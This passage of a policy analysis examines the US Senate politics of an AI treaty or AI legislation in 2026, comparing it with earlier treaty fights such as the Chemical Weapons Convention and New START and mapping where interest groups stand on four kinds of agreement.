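The most serious attempt at a compromise came on June 4, 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and in return require audits of the main frontier developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

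Leading the Future did not exist when the Senate voted in 2025, so that vote tested only the effect of lobbying. The super PACs' money came later, and after more than a year it has not produced the national law the network was founded to win. Public opinion has not produced a strict federal law either, although in a February poll by the AI Policy Institute, voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred safety rules to no regulation by 81 percent to 6.

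### From preemption to a treaty

In the preemption fight, the industry needed Congress to pass a bill, and its opponents only had to stop it. With a treaty, the industry's opponents would need the Senate to act, and the industry would only have to block it. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side often lost, but that defenders of existing policy usually won. The 99 to 1 vote fits both findings, so it is much less encouraging for treaty supporters, who would need 67 senators to approve something new, than for defenders of state AI laws.

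Not all of the coalition that opposed the moratorium would support a treaty. Governors and attorneys general opposed it because it took power from the states. A treaty would not give them that reason to join, and they might oppose its implementing legislation, since a federal licensing system could displace state laws. Developers might even make displacing those laws a condition of their support. Bannon, who also opposed the moratorium, has a record of opposing international commitments.

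The industry is more divided than it was in 2025, when Amodei was unusual among AI executives in opposing the moratorium, and this division helps supporters of an agreement. A treaty fight would begin with a well-funded network on each side, but neither network has campaigned on an international agreement. Public First's donors might disagree about one, since those who support testing American models may not support a deal with China.

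Democrats won at least seven Republican-held Senate seats in the elections, according to Franzen, so if they lost none of their own they will hold at least 54 in January. With 54 Democrats all in favor, a bill would need six Republican votes to end debate, and a treaty would need 13 to pass. Leading the Future told Axios in October that AI regulation would need 60 votes and a broad coalition.

The networks' spending on House races would matter only if an agreement were passed as ordinary legislation or needed a law to implement it. Their spending on Senate races could affect decisions for longer, because a senator elected in 2026 serves until January 2033 and could vote on an AI agreement years after the campaign advertisements ran.

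## How interest groups shaped earlier treaties

Interest groups' actions in earlier treaty fights are the best guide to how they might influence a Senate vote on an AI treaty. Between 1997 and 2012, some organized groups supported and others opposed each of five agreements. The Senate approved two of them, rejected one and never voted on the other two.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and it subjects ordinary chemical plants to international inspection. Despite the inspections, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 members had over 90 percent of U.S. capacity to make basic chemicals, had supported the ban for more than a decade, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

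The companies did not sell chemical weapons, so the ban did not reduce their sales. But they could have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with nonmembers in chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. The White House estimated that $600 million in sales was at risk. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, warned senators that allies would have to impose these restrictions on American companies, according to the transcript of an April 1997 hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Senate faced a deadline because the convention would take effect on April 29 with or without the United States.

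Smaller manufacturers opposed the treaty. Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented mostly family-owned companies, said at the hearing that an inspection could cost a company $10,000 to $500,000, which only large competitors could easily afford. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, did not want strangers looking at his machinery. Reinsch replied that only about 2,000 sites would have to file reports, most of them on a three-page form, and that inspectors would make routine visits to about 40 commercial plants a year. Plants that made plastics would not have to report. This did not fully answer Spears's objection, because another country could still demand a surprise inspection of any site.

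Some evidence supported the fear of espionage. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described practice inspections in which chemists tested soil and water from just outside rocket propellant buildings. They could usually tell what type of propellant the plant made, and they identified some ingredients of classified formulas. AI developers could make a similar objection to inspectors examining a data center's records.

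President Clinton met some of these objections. He announced an agreement to require warrants for involuntary searches of American businesses and to settle a dispute over the military's use of tear gas (Clinton, 1997). The Senate attached 28 conditions in all, including one that kept inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. It voted down five others that supporters thought would wreck the treaty, such as a requirement to wait for Russia to ratify first. Clinton also agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, which Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted. Helms let the treaty reach the Senate floor but still voted against it.

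The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with the support of all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans. The chemical industry's endorsement made it hard to argue that the treaty was simply bad for business. But supporters had only seven votes more than the two-thirds majority they needed, so they might well have lost without the conditions attached to the Senate's approval.

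### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

In October 1999, a Senate with nearly the same party balance rejected a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Forty-eight senators, only four of them Republicans, voted for it, and 51 voted against.

Senior military leaders and four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty. No large industry stood to gain or lose much. The three national laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons had more at stake, since they would give up testing in return for money to study the weapons with supercomputers and other kinds of experiments. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, Robinson (1999), who ran Sandia National Laboratories, describes how the White House won the laboratory directors' support four years earlier. He recalls officials asking, "What would it take to get you on-board?" They then added one concession after another until there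 were six "safeguards". The most important was a promise to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing if the laboratories could no longer vouch for a critical weapon.

By the time the directors testified, the bargain was weakening. Robinson complained that the officials who had negotiated it were gone and that budget officers treated the laboratories' requests like anyone else's. He also recalled that after an earlier test ban, the budget for keeping the country ready to test had fallen by about half every year. Tarter (1999), who directed Livermore, was encouraging on balance. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, he gave the testing substitute an "excellent chance" of success but added, "It is not a sure thing." But the doubts were enough for opponents, and one senator's speech in the Congressional Record cited a newspaper headline saying that experts thought a test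 ban could impair the safety of nuclear weapons.

Robinson was harsher about verification. The treaty banned nuclear explosions of any size, but its monitoring network was designed to detect those of about one kiloton or more. Robinson warned that the United States would obey the ban strictly while other countries tested below that level. Inspecting another country's territory would also require votes from 30 of the treaty council's 51 members. Robinson had negotiated the verification measures that persuaded the Senate in 1990 to approve an earlier treaty limiting underground nuclear tests, which made it hard for senators to dismiss him as an enemy of arms control.

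Robinson's objection is weaker by Paul Nitze's standard, under which only militarily significant cheating matters. Dunlop and du Preez's *The United States and the CTBT* cites a National Academy of Sciences study which concluded that the countries best able to hide small tests would gain little from them. That study appeared in 2002, three years after the Senate rejected the treaty.

Opponents were also better organized. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona began holding staff meetings in February 1999, and former defense secretaries quietly lobbied undecided Republicans on his behalf over the summer. By the end of September, around the time the White House began its main campaign, Kyl had 42 votes, eight more than he needed to block the treaty.

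Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, blames partisanship and a rushed debate for the treaty's defeat. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, argues that the Senate rejected a bad treaty on its merits. There is evidence for both views. Six former defense secretaries opposed the treaty in writing, which is hard to attribute to a grudge against Clinton. But 62 senators, including at least 17 Republicans, had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. Most of those Republicans then voted no, and some might have been persuaded with more time.

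### The Law of the Sea Convention

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention sets rules for shipping, fishing, naval passage and seabed mining. In 2012 its supporters looked likely to win. Thomas J. Donohue, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, told senators of the Chamber's "strong support" (*Testimony of Thomas J. Donohue*, 2012). Manufacturers, shipping companies and the American Petroleum Institute also supported it. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified in favor, according to the ABA Journal's *Governmental Affairs Report*.

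Oil companies supported the Law of the Sea convention because they wanted secure legal rights to drill more than 200 nautical miles from shore, and the Navy supported it because it wanted firmer rights of passage through other countries' waters. In return, companies would pay an international authority a share of what they produced beyond the 200-mile limit, rising to 7 percent after twelve years. Opponents objected to the payments and, even more, to foreign tribunals ruling on American conduct. Thirty-one senators warned in a letter that the convention could subject the United States to "a supranational government", according to TheBlaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012). On July 16, three more senators announced their opposition, bringing the total to the 34 needed to block a treaty.

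Business lobbyists called their defeat on the Law of the Sea treaty a minor setback, according to Roll Call's *Businesses Lose on Sea Treaty to Heritage* (2012). John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had planned a vote after the election and expected companies and military officers to win senators over by then, but the vote never took place.

The companies probably lost because defeat did not hurt them much. They could carry on without the treaty, and the Navy could keep sailing under the customary law that governs most navigation. Heritage Action (2012), the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, led a campaign among conservatives who cared deeply about sovereignty. Republican senators also had reason to fear their next primary. Richard Lugar, the treaty's leading Republican supporter, had lost his in May to a challenger who attacked him for working with Democrats.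 It is hard to know how much of this mattered to each senator. Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, one of the last three to declare, said she had read the treaty herself and that Heritage Action played no part in her decision.

The treaty had already stalled under a Republican president, so dislike of Obama cannot be the whole explanation either. In 2004, the Foreign Relations Committee approved it unanimously and the oil and mining industries supported it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Conservative Opposition Leaves U.N. Accord in Dry Dock* reported that it stalled after conservative groups attacked it.

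### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions but set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations in Japan, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing such terms. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican.

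Under the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would cause "serious harm" to the economy, or one that did not also set limits for developing countries in the same period. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* quotes both conditions.

Companies and unions that usually fought each other both opposed the Kyoto Protocol. Manufacturers feared higher energy costs, while unions feared that factories and jobs would move to countries without emissions limits. The AFL-CIO's Executive Council said a deal that did not bind developing countries to the same commitments could not work, according to an article in the Congressional Record (1997). The Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads* shows that the Chamber of Commerce, the National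 Association of Manufacturers, the United Mine Workers and the carpenters' union all belonged to a coalition that paid for advertisements against the treaty. Environmental groups supported limits, but the benefits would be spread across the world and over decades.

The resolution was not binding, and its unanimity is somewhat misleading because senators who wanted a climate treaty, including Kerry, also voted for it. They could support both the demand for wider participation and continued negotiations. But Clinton signed a protocol that did not meet the Senate's conditions, and he never submitted it for a vote.

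The exemption seems to have mattered more than the principle of helping poorer countries. In 1988, the Senate voted 83 to 0 for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but eventually bound them too. The AFL-CIO now supports the Paris climate agreement, under which every member, including China, makes a pledge.

### New START

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy and restored inspections that had lapsed with an earlier treaty. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* that the treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads.

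Kyl led the skeptics again, but this time he began by asking for more money to modernize nuclear weapons. In August 2010, he told reporters that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than the administration had pledged, but denied that he was setting a price, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). After Republicans gained six Senate seats in November, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year, and a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up."

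The administration eventually promised $85 billion over ten years for the weapons laboratories and factories, according to The Washington Times (2010). It also planned to spend well over $100 billion on missiles and bombers. Not all of this money was meant to win votes, because the weapons and buildings were aging and the government would have had to replace many of them anyway.

Kyl still voted no. The money did more to persuade other Republicans, including both senators from Tennessee, where the government processes uranium for its warheads. Johnny Isakson of Georgia praised amendments that protected missile defense and modernization, the two issues he called contentious, according to the Congressional Record (2010). Less than two years later, Isakson was one of the last three senators to come out against the Law of the Sea treaty. He was evidently willing to support some treaties, but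 wanted particular assurances about American strength.

The Obama administration had also recruited influential supporters for New START, including military commanders and every living Republican former secretary of state. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose predecessors had hedged on the test ban treaty in 1999, welcomed the administration's spending plan. On December 22, 2010, the Senate approved New START by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor.

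Robinson's warning about promises of money still applied, because in the first full budget after the vote, Congress gave the weapons complex about $400 million less than planned. But the larger modernization program survived and has outlasted the treaty, which expired in February 2026.

### Comparing the five cases

| Agreement | Main supporters | Main opponents | What supporters offered | Outcome |
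|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Large chemical companies; two former Republican presidents | Smaller manufacturers; Heritage Foundation | 28 conditions, including search warrants; merger of the arms control agency | Approved 74–26 in 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Military leaders; allied governments | Six former defense secretaries; Kyl | Six safeguards, with money for the laboratories | Rejected 48–51 in 1999 |
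| Law of the Sea Convention | Navy; Chamber of Commerce; oil companies | Heritage Action; conservative senators | Little new in 2012 | No vote after 34 senators declared opposition |
| Kyoto Protocol | Environmental groups | Manufacturers; coal companies; major unions | Nothing that met the Senate's two conditions | Never submitted after a 95–0 resolution |
| New START | Military leaders; Republican former secretaries of state | Kyl; other Republican leaders | $85 billion for the weapons complex; more for missiles and bombers | Approved 71–26 in 2010 |

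Large companies supported both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Law of the Sea, but only the chemical companies faced new trade restrictions if the Senate did nothing. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive if its members refused to trade in chips or AI services with countries outside it. The threat would be weaker than the one chemical companies faced in 1997, because American companies design most of the chips and build most of the leading models, so foreign governments would have less to withhold. They could still close their markets, which would matter to companies that sell AI worldwide.

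Kyoto is an example of how unequal obligations can quickly unite groups that agree on little else. The test ban imposed the same rule on everyone, but Robinson still argued that only the United States would fully obey it. Supporters of an AI agreement with China would therefore have to show both that the terms were equal and that cheating would not make them unequal in practice.

The test ban failed despite plenty of military support. New START differed because prominent Republicans outside the Senate backed it and the administration offered wavering senators what they had asked for. It also needed fewer Republican votes, since Democrats and allied independents held 58 Senate seats in 2010, compared with 45 Democrats in 1999. With only 45 Democrats, the same 13 Republican votes would have left New START nine short of the 67 it needed, so much of the apparent success of generals and money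 in 2010 was due to earlier elections.

Public support does not explain the results either, because the test ban was more popular than the chemical weapons treaty and still lost. In a poll before the chemical weapons vote, 75 percent of respondents said they would support a candidate who favored ratification, according to *Industry, business support CWC*. Kimball cites a June 1999 poll in which 82 percent, including 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the test ban.

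### Why an AI treaty could go differently

The chemical industry is a poor model for AI companies because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not ban anything the industry wanted to sell. The test ban and New START mostly restricted government weapons programs. A limit on frontier training would restrict the main business of AI companies, as Kyoto would have done to coal companies. That suggests stronger resistance than the convention met in 1997, although some AI developers, unlike coal companies, have asked for limits on their own work.

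The parties have also moved further apart. More than half of Republican senators voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and fewer than a third voted for New START. A treaty would probably need 13 Republican votes next year, the same number New START received. But nearly all of those 13 senators will have left the Senate by January, and their successors face primary voters who are more suspicious of international bodies.

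The Senate's approval of the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 suggests that party polarization does not always block treaties. The amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, passed by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor. The Chamber of Commerce and American manufacturers supported it, partly because the manufacturers had substitutes to sell and the amendment would eventually restrict trade with nonmembers. Senators also attached a declaration that China is not a developing country. But Congress had already ordered the same cuts in a 2020 law, so ratification required very little more of American companies.

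## How the groups would divide over four kinds of agreement

The next Senate will have more Democrats than early returns suggested. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska gave them 56 seats, including two independents who vote with them, according to AFP's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026). That lowers the number of Republicans an AI treaty would need from 13 to 11.

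### Counting to 67 and to 60

If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat is in favor, a treaty needs 11 Republicans (67 minus 56) and ending debate on a bill takes four (60 minus 56). Supporters need one more Republican for each Democrat who votes no:

| Democrats in favor | Republicans needed for a treaty | Republicans needed to end debate on a bill |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 11 | 4 |
| 50 | 17 | 10 |
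| 45 | 22 | 15 |
| 40 | 27 | 20 |

If three Republicans who dislike a treaty stay away, only 97 senators are present and the treaty needs 65 votes instead of 67. Absences don't help a bill in the same way, because ending debate still takes 60 votes. The House is less of an obstacle because Democrats won at least 260 of its 435 seats, so they could lose 42 of those votes and still pass a bill.

The president matters more than any senator because only he can bring the United States into an agreement. Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029 (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so an implementing bill that Trump opposed would need as many Senate votes as a treaty, plus the votes of at least 28 House Republicans.

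Mesa also describes a proposal by Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, that would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. The proposal would make a slowdown much easier to approve by legislation, but it needs 67 votes to be adopted.

### Who might supply the votes

Democrats could supply at most 56 votes. Eight of the nine seats they gained are in states Trump carried in 2024. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who would compromise with Republicans and those who want sweeping rules. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties insisted at a hearing that month on keeping the American lead over China.

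The clearest sign of support in the Senate is a letter of September 23 from Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier models, with "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. All 17 are Democrats, and they hold less than a third of the party's 56 seats. Asking a president to negotiate is also politically much easier for a senator than voting for limits on American companies.

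Twenty-nine House Democrats have asked for less, in a letter seeking shared red lines with China, a crisis channel and talks between researchers. Representative Ansari signed it four days after Gold reported on her letter to Trump. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) also lists Greg Casar as a signatory. Casar is promoting the ban on superintelligence too, so at least one supporter of a ban is willing to ask for something milder in the meantime.

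The only bipartisan request concerning China came from the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a House group led by Democrat Tom Suozzi and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick. On September 24, its leaders and AI working group asked Trump to coordinate more closely with China on testing and incident reporting. They did not propose any limit on development.

No Republican senator is known to support a binding AI agreement. Each senator below has at least shown interest in AI oversight, won the support of a group that wants it, or voted for an arms treaty. The last column is mostly conjecture about who could get a serious hearing from them.

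| Republican senator | Reason to think they might listen | Groups with the best access |
|---|---|---|
| Todd Young (Indiana) | Pressed the White House for more AI oversight | National security think tanks, retired officers |
| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Wants a vote on a federal program to assess AI systems | Populist right, pastors, Teamsters |
| John Thune (South Dakota) | Open to guardrails against the most serious threats | Business associations |
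| Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Public First supported his campaign | Public First, supporters of chip controls |
| Mike Rounds (South Dakota) | Ran AI forums with Chuck Schumer and Young in 2023 | Defense contractors, retired officers |
| Katie Britt (Alabama) | Cosponsored a bill on AI companions for children | Child safety groups, churches |
| Lisa Murkowski (Alaska) | Voted for New START | Retired officers, former diplomats |

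*Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Young was worried about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids. Thune said Congress could act against "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (Deseret News, 2026). Both were discussing domestic safeguards, which a senator can support while rejecting any deal with China.

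Four of these seven would be enough to pass a bill if no Democrat defected, but even with all seven a treaty would fall four votes short. That favors ordinary legislation over a treaty, at least until more Republicans take an interest.

Some of the new Democrats would also need persuading. Churches may have good access to Adam Hamilton of Kansas, a Methodist pastor, and James Talarico of Texas, who trained at a Presbyterian seminary. Unions have long been close to Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Leading the Future backed Annie Andrews's opponent in South Carolina, so it will have difficulty presenting itself to her as an ally.

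### Bootleggers and Baptists

Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI regulation with Prohibition borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists", which discusses laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on principle, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported the same laws, without having to meet the Baptists, because they could sell more when legal shops were shut.

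Andreessen uses the idea as an accusation, but Yandle offered it to explain which rules pass and last. It also helps explain the form those rules take. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal plants in effect had to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and producers of dirty eastern coal wanted to remove the advantage of cleaner western coal. A cheaper rule could have let plants choose how to cut their emissions, but the eastern producers would not have supported it.

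The closest thing to a Baptist coalition on AI is the group of twenty organizations that signed a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). They range from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. On September 16, they asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards written by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. No union or frontier developer signed.

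Frontier developers are the possible bootleggers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside testing and an American-led body with international reach, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. They could accept much of what the letter asks for. But Demis Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body, and the letter opposes letting companies set their own rules. The two sides could cooperate at first but would split over who writes the tests.

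The four tables below apply this to particular agreements. **S** marks a point the group has stated, **I** a point its conduct or business suggests, and **C** a conjecture.

### A treaty banning superintelligence

| Group | Likely position | Intensity | What it can bring to bear | What could change its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI | For (S) | Very high (I) | Draft text, volunteers, famous scientists (I) | Proof that developers can build it safely (I) |
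| ARI, Encode | Uncommitted (I) | Low (C) | Contacts in both parties (I) | An incident that makes a ban seem moderate (C) |
| Anthropic | Against (S) | High (C) | Money, technical expertise (I) | Deciding that safe development is impossible (S) |
| a16z, Meta, Nvidia | Against (I) | Very high (C) | Super PAC money, lobbyists (I) | Probably only a catastrophe (C) |
| Defense contractors | Against (C) | Medium (C) | Jobs in many states (I) | A military exemption (C) |
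| Construction unions | Against (I) | High (I) | Members who lobby locally (I) | Other large building projects (C) |
| AFT, SAG-AFTRA | For a ban (S), unclear on a treaty (C) | Low (I) | Members across the country (I) | Job protections (C) |
| Populist right | For a ban (S), against a world regulator (I) | High (C) | Broadcasters, primary voters (I) | Trump negotiating it himself (C) |

Many groups would support this treaty on moral grounds, but hardly any would profit from it. Companies that build verification equipment would, but they are tiny. Nearly every business with money to spend would lose sales or future products, and the groups that most want a ban have little access to the Republicans in the table above.

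If 40 Democrats supported such a treaty, it would also need 27 Republicans, more than half of the party's senators. It could not get that many without a very large change in opinion. A short treaty modeled on the 2025 superintelligence statement, with no compute limits or inspections, might win more votes, but nobody could check whether China was obeying it.

### A verified slowdown approved by legislation

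| Group | Likely position | Intensity | What it can bring to bear | What could change its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For, if rivals verifiably slow down too (S) | High in public, untested in lobbying (I) | Money, experts, data from its own evaluators (I) | Relaxed chip controls (C) |
| OpenAI | For in principle (S) | Medium (I) | Lobbyists, data center partners (I) | Terms that favor a competitor (C) |
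| MIRI, AI Futures Project | For, as a first step (I) | Medium (C) | Technical advice, credibility with worried voters (C) | A limit too weak to gain much time (C) |
| a16z, Meta | Against (I) | High (I) | Super PAC money, lobbyists (I) | Limits that apply only at the frontier (C) |
| Nvidia | Against (S) | High (I) | Access to Trump (I) | Renewed sales to China (C) |
| Palantir | Open, if adversaries stop too (I) | Low (C) | Standing with the Pentagon (I) | Proof of Chinese compliance (C) |
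| AFL-CIO | Uncommitted (I) | Low (I) | Influence with Democrats (I) | Worker protections (C) |
| Construction unions | Wary (C) | Medium (C) | Members who lobby locally (I) | Data centers that stay busy (C) |
| Populist right | Divided (C) | Medium (C) | Republican audiences (I) | Trump's signature (C) |

The Senate Democrats' letter comes closest to this agreement, which might pass with four Republicans. More companies might support it out of self-interest than would support a ban. A licensing system could benefit the leading companies, while a cap on only the best models could benefit companies that are behind, such as Meta. Meta is campaigning against rules that might help it, perhaps because it doubts they would stay limited to the best models.

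IFP suggests a form of pacing that would meet less opposition. It proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power from that work to serving customers or making AI safer. Developers could keep earning money from their data centers, construction unions would lose less work, and Nvidia would lose fewer orders.

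Verification would be weaker, because inspectors could no longer rely on counting chips. Encouragement is also hard to write into a binding agreement. Negotiators would probably need to set a firm limit on computing power for research and leave the rest free for serving customers.

### A standards body without China

| Group | Likely position | Intensity | What it can bring to bear | What could change its position |
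|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | For (I) | High (I) | Expertise, test results, money (I) | Foreign control over American releases (C) |
| ARI and the groups that signed its letter | For, if governments write binding tests (C) | Medium (C) | Contacts in both parties (I) | Company-written tests; loss of state laws (I) |
| a16z | Tolerant of tests that only inform (I) | Low (C) | Super PAC money (I) | Tests that become licenses (I) |
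| Chamber of Commerce | Possibly for (C) | Low (C) | Members in every state (I) | Extra rules on top of existing ones (C) |
| CSIS and similar think tanks | Mostly for (I) | Medium (I) | Former officials (I) | Leaks of sensitive test results (C) |
| MIRI, PauseAI | Lukewarm (C) | Low (C) | Public criticism (I) | A path to limits on China (C) |
| Populist right | Against foreign authority (I) | Medium (C) | Republican audiences (I) | A guarantee of American control (C) |

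This kind of agreement fits Yandle's theory best. Safety groups would get mandatory tests, and the leading developers would get one set of tests for most of their markets. Startups might find those tests harder to pass than the leading developers would. Several of the twenty-one governments that support the September appeal are likely members. IFP also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines and verification, so the same body could prepare for a later agreement with China.

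Few groups would strongly oppose this proposal, but few would push hard for it, because it would not restrain China. Senators could let it die by giving it no floor time. Its supporters would have a better chance if they attached it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill.

### Binding limits on autonomous weapons

| Group | Likely position | Intensity | What it can bring to bear | What could change its position |
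|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Human Rights Watch | For (S) | High (I) | Expertise, foreign allies, favorable polls (I) | A text with only voluntary rules (C) |
| Catholic leaders | For (S for the Vatican) | Medium (I) | Moral authority (I) | Exemptions that remove human control (C) |
| Evangelical leaders | Open (I) | Low (C) | Republican churchgoers (I) | Room for defensive weapons (C) |
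| Anduril | Against (I) | Very high (C) | Pentagon ties, factories (I) | Rules that exempt most of its products (C) |
| Lockheed Martin, RTX | Divided interests (I) | Medium (C) | Jobs in many states (I) | Exemptions for existing missiles and guns (C) |
| Heritage Foundation | Against (S) | High (I) | Conservative senators (I) | Little (C) |
| Frontier developers | Silent (I) | Low (I) | Evidence about unreliable models (I) | Freedom to speak without losing contracts (C) |
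| Retired officers | Divided (C) | Medium (C) | Credibility with undecided senators (I) | Proof that China and Russia would comply (C) |

The AI industry would have less reason to spend money on this vote than on the others, although a16z has invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The main bootlegger would be a maker of crewed aircraft such as Lockheed, but Lockheed could hardly campaign openly against weapons that the Defense Department, its largest customer, wants.

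A broad treaty would probably fail, but a narrow one requiring human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons might have the best chance of any AI treaty of reaching 67 Senate votes. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both said in November 2024 that humans should keep that control. Making this a binding obligation would cost contractors almost nothing, and few senators would want to defend letting software launch a nuclear missile. The obligation would be difficult to verify, and it would not slow frontier development.

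### Terms that could hold a coalition together or break it

Startups and universities would welcome an exemption for open-weight models well behind the frontier, and it could appeal to some Republicans. Two senior House Republicans recently urged Trump to support low-cost American models against Chinese competition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The exemption would also keep cheap competitors on the market, so it would test the frontier developers' motives. A developer that cared mainly about safety could accept it if the models passed strict tests, while one that wanted protection from competition would look for reasons to refuse. MIRI would object regardless.

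Export controls are harder to compromise on. Relaxing them could bring China into an agreement and soften Nvidia's opposition, but Amodei and many senators who distrust Beijing want to keep them. One possible compromise is to let China buy a fixed number of additional chips that report their location and are kept in inspected data centers. The United States could stop deliveries after a violation, but it could not get back the chips already sold.

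Defense-minded Republicans would probably demand a military exemption from a slowdown. A full exemption could hide forbidden training, so the agreement could instead let armed forces use any existing model but count their training toward the limit like anyone else's. The Pentagon would lose some freedom, and inspectors would need a way to check classified computers without reading what is on them.

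Developers might ask for antitrust relief before supporting any agreement. A broad exemption would alienate consumer groups such as Public Citizen and confirm the suspicion that the companies want a cartel. Protection limited to what the agreement requires would be enough for a slowdown and would not cover talks about prices or products. A company that insisted on covering those talks would be asking for more than safety requires.

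Worker protections would help keep Democrats together. Supporters could offer retraining money and a commitment to use union labor at government-funded verification sites. That commitment would probably lose fewer Republican votes than a new right to bargain over AI.

### How a second vote could split them

Even if a treaty leaves many of these disputes unresolved, Congress would have to settle them in the bill that carries it out. The weapons limits and the ban on superintelligence, as treaties, would face this problem most directly.

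State law is the dispute most likely to break up a coalition. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The groups behind the ARI letter want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Senators on both sides could vote for a treaty that didn't mention state law, then disagree when Congress had to decide whether California could add its own conditions to a federal license.

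Suppose 54 Democrats and 15 Republicans approve a treaty. If the implementing bill overrides state laws, 12 of those Democrats withhold their votes and the bill gets 57. If it leaves state laws alone, ten of the Republicans withhold theirs and it gets 59. Both versions fall short of the 60 votes needed, even though all 69 senators still support the treaty.

Congress would also have to choose an enforcer. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers meet a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That approach could suit a standards body, but it would be a poor way to enforce a slowdown with China, because the two governments could argue indefinitely about what was reasonable.

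Some members of Congress also want clearer limits on the regulator. After the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Publishing criteria and allowing quick appeals would probably lose an implementing bill few votes and might reassure companies that fear arbitrary decisions.

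Supporters could reduce the danger of a split by negotiating the bill before the treaty vote. The Senate could also forbid the president to complete ratification until the bill passed, as it did in 1986 with the Genocide Convention, whose bill then took more than two years to pass. This condition would keep the United States from making promises it had no law to enforce, but it would let 41 senators block a treaty that 67 had approved.

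### What would change the count most

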